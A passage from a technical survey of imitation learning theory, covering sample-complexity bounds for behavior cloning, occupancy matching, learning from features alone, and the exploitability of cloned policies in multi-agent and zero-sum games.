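3. It then considers only the paths that have at some point entered a state missing from the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert is in each state and takes each action along such paths.
4. Among the policies that satisfy step 2, it chooses the one whose computed probabilities along these paths come closest to the estimates.

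The second half is necessary because the first, by definition, contains no paths of this kind. Maximum likelihood could not make the choice in step 4. All policies that copy the recordings have the same likelihood, since the probability of the recordings does not depend on actions in states the recordings never reach.

On paths that stay within the recorded states, the learner and the expert act identically, so these paths contribute nothing to the loss. The remaining paths are rare, since the chance that by step t the expert has entered a state missing from the first half of the data is at most of order St/N. Estimating how a total probability m is spread over S states from N samples gives an error of order √(Sm/N). Plain matching has m = 1, but here m is about St/N, so the error at step t falls to S√t/N. Summing over the H steps gives a loss of order SH^(3/2)/N.

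With S = 100 and N = 100,000, the bounds compare as follows, ignoring constants:

| Method or limit | Order of the loss | H = 50 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | SH²/N | 2.5 | 40 |
| Matching raw frequencies | H√(S/N) | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| MIMIC-MD | SH^(3/2)/N | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Lower bound from 2020, known transitions | SH/N | 0.05 | 0.2 |

At the longer horizon, cloning could lose a fifth of the maximum reward and MIMIC-MD about 1.4%. MIMIC-MD also satisfies the bound for plain matching, which is the smaller of its two bounds when N is below SH. Plain matching has a smaller bound than cloning until N reaches SH², which is 250,000 trajectories at the shorter horizon.

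The lower bound in the table comes from a problem where every action leaves the agent in its starting state and only the expert's action earns a reward. If that state is missing from the recordings, the learner has to guess the expert's action. Knowing the transitions does not help, because they are the same for every action.

This left a gap of √H between the upper and lower bounds. The improvement also depended on the expert being deterministic. For experts that randomize, the 2020 paper gave no better guarantee with known transitions than without them.

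### Why the exponent is 3/2

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues settled how the loss depends on the horizon H. With three or more states, every learner that knows the transitions has a loss of at least order H^(3/2)/N in some problem, with constant probability. With only two states, MIMIC-MD's loss is nearly linear in H. They also showed that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time when its optimization problem, which originally involved polynomials of degree H, is rewritten as a convex program.

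The main example has four states. The agent waits in one state and, at each step, moves to a junction with probability 1/N. At the junction the expert turns left or right, and its choice at one step is unrelated to its choice at another. After turning, the agent can never leave that side, and one of the two sides gives a reward of 1 per step.

The learner knows this map exactly. But the junction comes up at any given step only about once in N trajectories, so the recordings lack the expert's choice for roughly 37% of the steps. Each wrong guess shifts the probability of ending up on the left by about 1/N. Errors to the left and right partly cancel, so after t steps the total error is typically of order √t/N. Summing over steps gives a loss of order H^(3/2)/N. Favoring one side would not be safe, because the learner doesn't know which side gives the reward. When the transitions are unknown,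 all the errors can lead to the same bad state. They then add up to t/N, and the loss is quadratic in the horizon.

The learner can do better in the four-state problem if it can assume that the expert's policy is optimal, because it can then pool the recorded choices. If the expert reached the junction ten times and turned left six times, the learner turns left with probability 0.6 at every step. Averaged over possible datasets, its probability of ending up on the left differs from the expert's by only about 1/N. No policy can outscore an optimal expert, so large gains on some datasets cannot offset large losses on others, and a small average loss means that large losses are rare. The loss in this problem drops to order H/N, up to a logarithmic factor. With unknown transitions, however, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case.

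The same idea works for any single state in any MDP. Some policy visits that state with the right average probability, to within order 1/N, however long the horizon. The paper leaves open whether one policy can do this for all states at once. Such a policy would reduce the loss to SH/N when the expert is optimal.

### Using rollouts when the transitions are unknown

Few learners start with exact transition probabilities. Swamy and colleagues use a simulator instead, in a method called replay estimation. The learner runs new episodes in which it plays the expert's recorded action in each state, and stops when it reaches a state without one. These episodes combine pieces of different recordings and average out the chance variation in them. In the noisy example above, replaying the expert's action many times would bring the estimated shares of the two states close to one half. For paths that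 leave the recorded states, the learner still relies on the recordings alone. The resulting loss depends on H and N in the same way as MIMIC-MD's, and the method improved results on several simulated control tasks.

Unless a simulator can be run without limit, the number of rollouts matters too. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) surveys the known rates. One method, from Xu and colleagues (2023), reaches a loss of ε with about SH^(3/2)/ε demonstrations and S²AH³/ε² rollouts, where A is the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and ε = 1, that is about 35,000 demonstrations instead of the 250,000 that cloning needs, but also 5 billion rollouts, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, and real problems may need far fewer. Still, the exchange makes sense only where a rollout takes far fewer resources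 than a demonstration from the expert.

Li and colleagues also proved lower bounds on both demonstrations and rollouts. Their analysis uses demonstrations to estimate the reward and rollouts to learn the transitions. The lower bound on rollouts shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows, which is consistent with cloning needing no rollouts when demonstrations are plentiful.

### Demonstrations that do not show actions

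Cloning is impossible if the recordings leave out the expert's actions. For example, a video of a car shows how it moves but not what the driver does with the pedals. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, call this problem imitation learning from features alone.

A feature vector φ(s, a) is a list of numbers that describes a situation, such as a car's speed and its distance from the center of the lane. The learner is given the feature vectors from the expert's episodes and the form of the reward, a weighted sum of the features ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, but not the weights w. The length of the vector w is at most W, which limits how strongly the reward can depend on the features. If the features only identify the state, the learner's data show only which states the expert visited.

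The setting has an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, and H here stands for 1/(1 − γ). If λ(π) is the average feature vector under the occupancy of π, the value of π is H⟨λ(π), w⟩. The learner's loss is therefore at most HW times the distance between its own average feature vector and the expert's. From n expert samples, the learner can estimate the expert's average to within order 1/√n, so reaching a loss of ε takes about W²H²/ε² samples. With W = 1 and H = 100, and ignoring constants, that is 400 samples for a loss of 5 and 10,000 for a loss of 1.

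Moulin and colleagues proved that no method can do better than this order, even with unlimited access to the environment. Their proof uses two problems with the same transitions. One gives a reward of W in the first state, and the other gives it in the second. In one problem the expert spends slightly more than half its time in the first state, and in the other exactly half. The learner knows how to reach either state but has to find out which one the expert is aiming for, and telling such similar frequencies apart takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. A single recorded action would be enough to identify the expert, because the two experts always act differently.

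They also proved a lower bound on rollouts, of order dH²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features, that holds even with unlimited expert data. There are again two states, and the learner can tell from the expert's data which one is good. One action keeps the agent in the good state slightly more often than the others do, but the learner cannot tell which action it is from the data, so it has to try the actions and compare. Without rollouts, it cannot solve the problem. If the data included the expert's actions, the learner could copy them.

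### Exploring without a coverage assumption

Their algorithm, FRA-IL, assumes a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are linear in known features. It repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy for an episode.
2. It compares a feature vector sampled from its own behavior with the expert's average and adjusts its guess of the reward weights. If the expert stays closer to the center of the lane, for example, the weight on staying there goes up.
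3. It improves its policy for the new reward guess, using transition estimates from all the episodes so far.

The estimates in step 3 are unreliable where the learner has little experience, so it adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state-action pair:

bonus(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)).

Here β is a constant, and the matrix Λ records which feature directions the learner has tried and how often. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus for a pair visited n times is β/√(1 + n). An untried action gets a bonus of β, which falls to β/10 after 99 tries.

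Bonuses can accumulate over repeated updates and make the value estimates grow without limit. To prevent this, the algorithm adds an imaginary state called heaven, which gives the maximum reward forever. In its calculations, each action leads to heaven with a probability that rises with the bonus. For a poorly explored action, a fixed maximum value then largely replaces the unreliable estimate. This keeps the action's estimated value bounded but still high enough to encourage exploration.

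The method needs no assumption about coverage because it never has to convert an error from one distribution to another. Let V̂ be the learner's optimistic estimate for its current policy π. The loss, measured with the current reward guess, splits into two parts:

V(πE) − V(π) = [V(πE) − V̂] + [V̂ − V(π)].

The optimism keeps the average of the first part small, even if the learner has never been where the expert goes. The second part depends on the bonuses at the states the learner visits, which are also where it collects new data. Large bonuses shrink as the learner gains experience at those states, so the average bonus falls toward zero as the episodes accumulate. The concentrability coefficient does not appear, and the environment does not have to lead the learner everywhere by itself. The method does require every episode to restart from the same starting distribution.

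FRA-IL needs about d³H^(9/2)/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This episode count has the best possible dependence on ε but exceeds the lower bound on episodes by a factor of d²H^(5/2). The number of expert samples FRA-IL needs matches the lower bound on expert samples.

### Where rollouts cannot replace the expert

By exploring, the learner can find out where every action leads, but not what the expert would do in a state the expert never visited. Whether this matters depends on how the actions differ. In the cliff-edge example from the previous section, the learner found out how to leave the rest area from one query. With rollouts instead, it could find the exit by trying each action, and it could see from the recordings that the expert spends its time elsewhere. But if all the actions lead to the same place and differ only in their hidden rewards, no number of rollouts can identify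 the right one.

A single agent often doesn't need to know what the expert would do off the expert's path, because it only has to return to that path. In a game, an opponent may prevent the learner from returning, and then knowing the transitions is not enough.

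## How coverage enters when the goal is an equilibrium

In a single-agent task, a clone stays among the expert's states until it makes an error. In a game, the other player can take the clone to a state missing from the recordings, even if the clone copies every recorded action perfectly.

### Value and regret

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a small value gap from a small regret gap, two goals that coincide for a single agent. In its setting, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, much as a navigation app directs drivers. The value gap is the most that any player loses when everyone follows the learned recommendations instead of the expert's. Regret is the most that any player could gain by deviating while the others obey, and the regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. If the expert's recommendations form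 an equilibrium, the expert's regret is zero and the regret gap measures exploitability. The paper mainly treats correlated equilibria, in which the recommendations to different players may depend on each other, but its algorithms also work for independent policies and Nash equilibria.

With one agent, the best deviation is the optimal policy, whatever the mediator recommends. Regret is the optimal value minus the value of the recommended policy. The optimal value cancels when we subtract one regret from another, so the regret gap equals the value gap. With several players, the value of a deviation depends on how the others would act in the states it leads to, including states that nobody visits when everyone follows the recommendations.

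Tang and colleagues use a game in which two players share a reward to show how much the value gap and the regret gap can differ. The expert's first actions lead to a path without rewards. If player 1 deviates, the players instead reach a junction, where the expert's actions ensure that neither player can reach a reward by deviating alone. The learner copies the expert everywhere except at the junction, where its action lets player 1 reach a path worth H − 2 in total. Players who obey never reach the junction, so the learner's occupancy equals the expert's. The value gap is therefore zero under every reward function, but the regret gap is H − 2.

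This deviation benefits both players because they share the reward. The large regret gap means only that the learned policies are not an equilibrium. But in a zero-sum game, the clone loses whatever the deviating player gains.

The example also rules out occupancy matching as a general remedy, even with unlimited recordings and rollouts.

### Decomposing the Nash gap

In May 2025, Freihaut and colleagues worked out which of the clone's errors matter in a two-player zero-sum game. Let μ* be a best response to the clone ν̂, and ν* a best response to the clone μ̂. The Nash gap is V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ̂, ν*). Adding and subtracting the value of the expert pair gives

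Nash gap(μ̂, ν̂) = [V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μE, νE)] + [V(μE, νE) − V(μ̂, ν*)].

Now we use the fact that the experts are in equilibrium. Player 1 has no better policy against νE than μE, so V(μE, νE) is at least V(μ*, νE). Player 2 has no better policy against μE than νE, so V(μE, νE) is at most V(μE, ν*). Substituting both gives

Nash gap(μ̂, ν̂) ≤ [V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ*, νE)] + [V(μE, ν*) − V(μ̂, ν*)].

Only one policy changes within each bracket. In the first, player 1 plays μ* throughout and player 2 switches from the expert to the clone. With μ* fixed, the game is an MDP for player 2, and the performance difference lemma applies. Let e_h(s) be the total variation distance between νE and ν̂ in state s at step h. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expert-weighted form of the lemma gives

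V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ*, νE) ≤ H Σ_h Σ_s d_h(s; μ*, νE) e_h(s).

The second bracket has the same bound with the roles reversed, so it uses the errors of μ̂ and the weights d_h(s; μE, ν*). If rewards range from −1 to 1, both bounds double.

The weights come from a match in which player 1 plays to exploit the clone but faces the expert. For a single agent, the expert-weighted lemma used the occupancy that produced the recordings, so it needed no coverage coefficient. Here the expert plays only one of the two sides, while the recordings come from matches in which it plays both.

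The coefficient enters in the next line, through a change of measure from the exploiter's states to the recorded ones:

Σ_s d_h(s; μ*, νE) e_h(s) ≤ C(μ̂, ν̂) Σ_s ρ_h(s) e_h(s).

As before, ρ_h is the distribution of recorded states at step h. C(μ̂, ν̂) is the largest ratio of the exploiter's probability of reaching state s at step h to ρ_h(s), over all states and steps, both players, and all best responses to the two clones.

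### From the coefficient to a number of recordings

The remaining sum is the ordinary cloning error on the recorded states. In a state with N(s) recorded visits and A actions, the clone's distance from a randomizing expert is of order √(A/N(s)). The average of this distance over the recorded states is of order √(SA/N) for N trajectories and S states. Summing over H steps and multiplying by the lemma's factor of H gives a Nash gap of order C(μ̂, ν̂) H² √(SA/N).

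This bound depends on a clone that does not exist until the data are in. For a guarantee in advance, we replace the coefficient with C_max, its largest value over all policy pairs the learner might output. As Freihaut and colleagues state the result in October 2025, behavior cloning reaches a Nash gap of ε with

N of order H⁴ S A C_max² / ε²,

where A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions and logarithmic factors are left out. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives 4 million trajectories if C_max is 1, and 400 million if it is 10.

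The square on C_max makes the requirement look worse than it is. A state that makes up 1% of the data takes 100 times as many recordings to learn as one that is always there, not 10,000 times as many. The square appears because the proof takes out the largest ratio first and only then averages the errors. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the weighted sum instead gives

Σ_s d(s) e(s) ≤ √(Σ_s d(s)²/ρ(s)) · √(Σ_s ρ(s) e(s)²) ≤ √C · √(Σ_s ρ(s) e(s)²).

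The last factor is again of order √(SA/N), so the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to C_max. The next section shows that no offline method can remove this dependence in general.

### Four coverage conditions

The analyses use four conditions, which differ in whose deviations the recordings have to cover:

- **Full support, β:** ρ_h(s) ≥ β > 0 for every state that can arise at step h, whoever has to deviate to get there.
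- **C_max:** the recordings cover the states that one player reaches against the other's expert policy, when that player best-responds to any policy the learner might output.
- **C(μ̂, ν̂):** the same, but only for best responses to the policies actually learned.
- **C(E):** the same, but only for best responses to the expert policies μE and νE.

Every state has probability at most 1, so every ratio is at most 1/β, and C(E) ≤ C_max ≤ 1/β. The coefficient at the learned policies is also at most C_max, but it can be higher or lower than C(E). It is often lower when the expert's opponent has several equally good replies, because small errors in the clone usually leave only one of them optimal.

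The definitions vary between papers. Tang and colleagues average the state distribution over the steps before comparing it with β. In their May paper, Freihaut and colleagues use discounted occupancies and add the two players' ratios, so the smallest possible coefficient is 2. They call this coefficient "single policy deviation concentrability". The October paper takes the larger of the two ratios at each step, which makes the minimum 1, and calls C_max "all-policy deviation concentrability". The list above follows the October version.

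A small game separates the conditions. It adapts a three-state example from the October paper, with payoffs chosen here for illustration. Player 2 starts by choosing between a quiet room, where nobody scores, and a side room, where the players play a coin game at each of the remaining steps. Player 1's score in the coin game is:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1 | −1 |
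| Player 1 shows tails | 0 | 0.5 |

In equilibrium, player 1 shows heads 20% of the time and earns 0.2 per round whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore stays in the quiet room. The recordings never show the side room, so the clone of player 1 has only the uniform placeholder there. Player 2 can enter, show tails every time, and gain 0.25 per round. Over 50 steps, the Nash gap is 12.25, and adding recordings does not reduce it.

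Entering the side room is the best plan against the clone, even though it is a mistake against the expert. Freihaut and colleagues call such deviations irrational because an equilibrium policy would punish them. C_max includes these deviations, but C(E) does not.

Changing the rules changes which conditions hold:

| Version of the game | β | C(E) | C(μ̂, ν̂) | C_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side room opens only if both players turn a key, and neither expert does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
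| One episode in 1,000 starts in the side room by chance | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000, later 1 | 1,000 |
| The original rules | 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Player 1 pays a fee of 0.2 per round in the side room, and the expert still never enters | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

When the side room needs two keys, the recordings lack full support, but cloning still works. The clone's behavior in the side room matters only if the clone first turns its key, and it learns from the recordings not to turn it.

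With chance starts, the clone gradually learns the coin game. Once it shows heads less than a third of the time in every round, player 2 no longer gains by entering the side room, and the coefficient at the learned policies drops from 1,000 to 1. The clone would have to be more accurate than this if the room's equilibrium value were closer to zero.

With the fee, the side room is worth exactly zero, so entering it is one of player 2's best responses to the expert. This makes even C(E) infinite.

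### Unique best responses

Freihaut and colleagues suggested in May that cloning should work well if each expert policy is the only best response to the other. They also wrote that C(μ̂, ν̂) becomes C(E) with infinite data, though this can fail when the learner has only recordings. If the clone approaches the expert in every state, best responses to the clone approach best responses to the expert, so the coefficient cannot stay above C(E). But a clone trained on recordings approaches the expert only in recorded states. Under the original rules of the coin game, for example, C(E) is 1 and C(μ̂, ν̂) is infinite however much data the learner has.

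Uniqueness helps only under a strict reading. If the expert pair never visits some state at some step, a policy that differs only there has the same value and is also a best response. Strict uniqueness for both players therefore requires the experts to visit every state where the players have a choice, which makes C_max finite. A looser reading requires only that all best responses lead to the same states. The original coin game meets this condition, but cloning still fails in it.

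The May paper gives entropy-regularized games as a case with unique best responses. In these games, players receive a bonus for randomizing, scaled by a temperature τ. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's regularized value. Every action has some chance of being played, so the recordings eventually include every state that the players' actions can reach. This may take a long time, because at τ = 1 an action worth 10 less than the best one is played about once for every 22,000 times the best one is. The resulting policies are an equilibrium of the regularized game, but only an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

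### Recordings from several equilibria

Games often have more than one equilibrium, and recordings from several of them can cover more states. The denominator of the coefficient is then the average of those equilibria's occupancies. In the version with the fee, player 2 loses nothing by entering the side room, so some equilibria include it. If half the recordings come from such an equilibrium, the coefficient falls from infinity to 2. Under the original rules, no equilibrium includes the side room, so mixing equilibria does not help cover it.

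Freihaut and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, where two players on a 3 × 3 board race to a goal and the 72 states record their positions. The clone's Nash gap was smaller when the expert mixed several equilibria than when it played a single one, but in both cases the gap stopped shrinking as the data grew. They also note that C_max is hard to calculate even for a board of this size, so a practitioner could not easily have predicted the failure. They computed the equilibria themselves, whereas in practice, according to the May paper, it is rarely realistic to have recordings of several.

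In games that are not zero-sum, cloning players from a mixture of equilibria can produce players who are not in equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, 2 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Both matching choices are equilibria. If half the recordings come from each equilibrium, independently cloned players choose each action half the time and fail to match in half of their games. Each earns 0.75 on average, but either player could earn 1 by always choosing the second action, so the clones are not in equilibrium.

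### Full support and MALICE

If the expert visits every state, unlimited recordings determine its whole policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that, in this case, a learner that exactly matches the expert's occupancy of state-action pairs has a Nash gap of zero. Matching only the state occupancy does not guarantee this. In the paper's three-state example, the learned pair visits each state as often as the expert pair does, but the expert players coordinate their actions and the learned players do not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Nash gap is at least 167. Recordings without actions can therefore be enough for a single agent but give no such guarantee in games, even with perfect coverage.

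With finite data, the size of β matters. Tang and colleagues bound the regret gap of cloning by order uHε/β, where ε is the average cloning error on the recorded states. The number u, which extends recoverability to games, is the largest loss one wrong joint action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards, even while one player keeps deviating. A variant of the junction game shows that the bound is tight. Suppose the expert reaches the junction in 2% of episodes and the clone errs there half the time. With 50 steps, the average cloning error is only 0.0002 per step, but if u is 20, a player who always goes to the junction gains 9 units more against the clone than against the expert.

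The bound for adversarial imitation with rollouts is of the same order and is also tight, because rollouts do not reveal the expert's action at the junction. Tang and colleagues warn that 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon. If a state can be reached only through ten consecutive choices, each of which the expert makes 10% of the time, β is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

Their algorithm MALICE, which is short for "Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts", removes 1/β from the formula. It uses recordings and rollouts but does not query the expert:

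1. For every player and every possible deviation, the learner runs its current policy with that deviation and notes which states come up.
2. It weights each recorded example by the state's probability in those runs divided by its probability in the recordings.
3. It takes the largest weighted error over all deviations as the loss for this round and updates its policy with a no-regret method.
4. After many rounds, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

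The regret gap is then at most of order uHε, where ε is now the weighted error, which can be up to 1/β times as large as the ordinary one. The bound no longer includes a coverage term, but poor coverage makes it harder to get a small ε, and the paper does not calculate how many recordings this takes.

Weighting helps when a policy cannot fit every state and must prioritize some. In the tabular case with log loss, it changes nothing, because the recorded frequencies minimize the error in each state separately and therefore minimize every weighted sum. The loop over deviations is also an obstacle, since a player with 3 actions and 20 states has about 3.5 billion policies even if we count only deterministic ones. Tang and colleagues leave practical approximations to future work.

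### Dominant strategies

In some games, cloning is safe without extra coverage. Bergerault and colleagues looked for efficiently computable bounds on the Nash gap that vanish when the imitation error is zero. Bounds based on C(μ̂, ν̂) can lack both properties.

Their clearest positive result concerns dominant strategies. A policy is dominant if it is a best response to everything the other players might do. Suppose every expert policy is dominant, and let ε be the largest average error of any player at any step, measured as the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities. With n players, the Nash gap of the clones is at most

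2nεH².

No coverage coefficient appears because the decomposition holds for any best response μ* to the clone, and under dominance μE is one. With μ* = μE, the weights d_h(s; μ*, νE) are the expert pair's own occupancy. The clone may have other best responses that lead to unrecorded states, but all best responses earn the same value against the clone, so the bound for μE applies to them too.

If two runners in separate lanes are each scored on the difference in their progress, each has a dominant strategy, because running as well as possible is best whatever the other does. With 50 steps, ε = 0.001 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. In the coin game, staying in the quiet room is best against the expert but not against the clone, so it is not a dominant strategy and the bound does not apply.

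### Continuity of best responses

Dominance is rare in competitive games, so Bergerault and colleagues also define a weaker condition. Suppose the other players' policies change by at most ε on average over the expert's states. The game is δ-continuous at the equilibrium if every best response to the changed policies then stays within δ(ε) of the expert's policy, again on average over the expert's states. The Nash gap of the clones is at most

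(2nε + δ(ε))H².

δ is 0 for dominant strategies and reaches its maximum of 2 when the best response never takes the expert's action. If δ is small, a player exploiting the clone acts almost exactly like the expert in the states the expert visits, and so rarely leaves them. The bound therefore holds even if the recordings cover no other states.

The condition is hard to meet in long games. With rewards between −1 and 1, the Nash gap is at most 2H, so the bound is informative only if δ(ε) is below 2/H, or 0.04 for 50 steps. In the coin game, the clone of player 1 makes no errors on recorded states, yet player 2's best first move changes completely, so δ is 2 for every ε.

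Full support does not guarantee continuity either. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which the expert pair reaches a critical state only at the end of a long chain. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed cloning error ε of 0.01, a chain of 986 states gives the critical state so little weight that the clone can be wrong there every time and stay within that error. One best response to this clone differs from the expert's policy in every state. Since a chain can be made long enough for any ε, no δ below 2 works for all games with full support.

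The paper predicts that entropy regularization will make best responses more continuous, and it tests this in a game of tag on a 2 × 3 grid. The test computed the regularized equilibrium, added random noise to it in every state, and measured how far the best responses moved. Higher temperatures generally led to smaller values of δ. The paper notes that a smaller δ lowers the upper bound but not necessarily the Nash gap itself. Because the test added noise in every state, it also did not reproduce the most dangerous clone, which is accurate in the recorded states and arbitrary elsewhere.

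### Predicting exploitability from the imitation error

Bergerault and colleagues show that even the lowest possible exploitability of a clone is hard to calculate from its imitation error alone. Given a game and a distance ε, it is PPAD-hard to find the smallest Nash gap of any policy whose occupancy is exactly ε away from that of some equilibrium. This holds even for two players, a single step and fully known rewards.

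The proof uses a solver for this task to find an equilibrium. It lowers the reward of one action at a time so far that no player would choose it, then checks whether the smallest possible gap rises. If it does, the equilibrium needs that action. Once all the necessary actions are known, linear programming finds their probabilities.

The result does not apply to zero-sum games, because its proof relies on the difficulty of finding equilibria in general games, and linear programming solves the one-step zero-sum case directly. It also concerns only predictions made from the error alone. If the game and the learned policies are known, the actual Nash gap can be computed by solving one MDP per player. An imitation learner can't do this because the reward is hidden.

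### Very large populations

The coverage problem takes a different form in mean-field games, where no single agent can affect the others. These games model a very large population of identical agents, each of which responds to how the population is distributed over the states. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies such games with random shocks that hit every agent at once, such as a change in a financial market.

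If one agent uses the clone and everyone else follows the expert, the agent loses at most order H²ε, as in the single-agent theory. If the whole population uses the clone, the bound on exploitability contains the factor (1 + L)^H, where L measures how strongly the transitions and the agents' policies react to changes in the population. When H is 50 steps, this factor is about 117 if L is 0.1 and about 640 million if L is 0.5. Measuring the error by the difference in state-action occupancy instead gives a bound that grows only with H².

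Neither bound contains a concentrability coefficient. A lone deviator cannot lead the population into unfamiliar states, so the danger is that the population drifts as everyone's small errors add up. The damage from that drift is limited because rewards, transitions and policies are assumed to change gradually with the population. In a two-player game, by contrast, one deviating opponent can completely change the states the clone faces.

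## Lower bounds for learning an equilibrium from recorded play

Cloning fails in some games because an opponent can force play into states that the recordings lack. A better offline method might still succeed with the same recordings, and ruling that out requires a proof that every offline learner fails in some game.

No single game is hard for every learner, because a program could have that game's equilibrium built in and output it without looking at the data. The proofs therefore use a family of games that produce identical recordings but require different behavior in a state the recordings never show, so whatever the learner outputs will be wrong for at least one of them.

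The unrecorded state is essential to these proofs. Earlier lower bounds for offline reinforcement learning in zero-sum games used one-step games that differ only in the reward of a single action pair missing from the data. Freihaut and colleagues point out in their May 2025 paper that such games are not hard for imitation, because the learner can copy the expert's equilibrium actions from the recordings.

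Three papers' worth of work led to the current bounds, which differ in the learners they cover and in what those learners know:

| Result | Learners covered | What the learner has | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | One particular learner | Unlimited recordings | The junction is missing | H − 2 |
| Freihaut and colleagues, May 2025 | Every offline learner | Unlimited recordings and the transition probabilities | C(E) is infinite | Order 1/(1 − γ) |
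| Freihaut and colleagues, October 2025, corollary | Every offline learner | Unlimited recordings | C(E) is finite, C_max is infinite | At least (H − 1)/60 |
| Freihaut and colleagues, October 2025, theorem | Every offline learner | N samples | C_max is finite | Order ε, unless N is at least of order C_max/ε² |

### The junction game

The 2024 result uses the junction game from the previous section, where a learner matches the expert's occupancy exactly and still has a regret gap of H − 2. Each player has three actions at the junction, and play enters the rewarding path when player 1 plays its second action and player 2 plays its first. Both experts play their third action at the junction, while the learner in the theorem has both players play their first.

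The theorem does not prove that every learner fails, because a different learner might pick the third action by luck and have no regret. Tang and colleagues argue informally for that broader claim, on the grounds that no learner can minimize regret without knowing what the expert would do in the missing states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes the result in the stronger form, as a game in which any offline learner has regret that grows linearly with the horizon.

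Relabeling the actions gives a version of the stronger claim. Suppose we shuffle the names of player 2's actions at the junction, so that any of the three may be the one that lets player 1 open the path. The recordings are the same for every labeling, so any learner gives that action an average probability of 1/3 across the labelings. Any learner that copies the recorded actions at the start therefore has a regret of at least (H − 2)/3, or 16 when H is 50, for some labeling.

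This argument works only if the learner does not know the transition probabilities. As Freihaut and colleagues show, a learner that knows them can identify the third action as safe. If both players choose it, play returns to the recorded path, and neither player can prevent this by deviating alone. This is the single-agent remedy of steering back to familiar states, and it reduces the Nash gap in the junction game to zero.

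### Why known transitions do not help

The May 2025 paper constructs games in which steering back is impossible. For every offline learner, there is a zero-sum game with infinite C(E) in which the learner's expected Nash gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Neither unlimited recordings nor exact knowledge of the transitions reduces this gap.

The game has these rules:

- If both players choose the expert's actions at the start, play follows a path where nobody scores. Any other pair of actions leads to a gate.
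- At the gate, each player has one safe action. If at least one player chooses it, nobody ever scores.
- If neither player chooses the safe action, one of them wins a point from the other at every later step.
- Each pair of actions at the gate leads to a different state.

With three actions per player, player 1's reward per step after the gate is:

| | Player 2 plays safe | Player 2 plays risky 1 | Player 2 plays risky 2 |
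|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays risky 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1 plays risky 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The experts follow the scoreless path and would play safe at the gate. Either player alone can force a visit to the gate. Doing so against the expert doesn't lower the player's payoff, because the expert plays safe there, so going to the gate is a best response to the expert. The recordings never include the gate, so C(E) is infinite.

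Against the clone, player 2 can do better by going to the gate and playing "risky 2", which wins unless player 1 plays safe. The learner cannot tell which of player 1's three actions is safe. The family contains one game for each possibility, so the probability that the clone plays safe averages 1/3 over the family. In at least one of the games, player 1 loses at least 2/3 of a point per step on average. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is about 65.

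The paper adds an equal loss for player 2 to get a bound of 1/(1 − γ). But under the rules in its proof, player 1 has no winning reply to "risky 2", so a learner that has player 2 choose this action may incur no loss for player 2. Player 1's loss alone gives a gap of order 1/(1 − γ), so the correction changes only the constant.

The argument also requires the safe action at the gate to be unrelated to the expert's action at the start. The paper's notation uses the same index for both, which would let the learner infer the safe action from the recordings. But the proof treats all the games as identical at the start, which they are if the two actions are indexed separately.

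A learner that knows the transitions knows that the nine action pairs at the gate lead to nine different states, and that none of them leads back to the recorded path. Some of these states are as harmless as the recorded path, but the learner cannot tell which, because it does not see rewards. All games in the family can have the same transitions and differ only in their hidden rewards, so knowing the transitions does not help the learner identify the game.

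### What this means for rollouts

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can simulate any number of rollouts, so real ones would give it no new information. The lower bound therefore also applies to every learner that has recordings and unlimited rollouts but cannot query the expert. Such learners include occupancy matching, adversarial imitation learning and replay estimation.

Freihaut and colleagues point out that the reverse holds for a single agent, where knowing the transitions improves the worst case but querying the expert does not, provided the learner can represent the expert's policy. In the gate game, knowing the transitions does not help, but a single query at the gate would reveal the safe action of whichever player the learner asks about.

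### Why finite C(E) is not enough

Cloning has a guarantee when C_max is finite, and learning an equilibrium is impossible in some games where C(E) is infinite. The gate game left open whether a method better than cloning could work when C(E) is finite but C_max is infinite.

In October 2025, Freihaut and colleagues ruled this out with a game with only three states. Player 2 moves the game from s₁ to either s₂ or s₃, and player 1's action in s₁ has no effect. Neither player receives a reward in s₂. In s₃, the players play a one-step game that favors player 1 when both play well. For a longer horizon, the players repeat this one-step game for the remaining steps.

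The coin game in the previous section has this layout, with the quiet room as s₂ and the side room as s₃. Player 2 never enters s₃ in equilibrium, so the recordings don't show how player 1 should play there. Player 2 can therefore exploit the clone by entering s₃, and C_max is infinite even though C(E) is 1.

Cloning had a Nash gap of 12.25 over 50 steps in the coin game. A second version of the game shows why no other offline method is guaranteed to do better.

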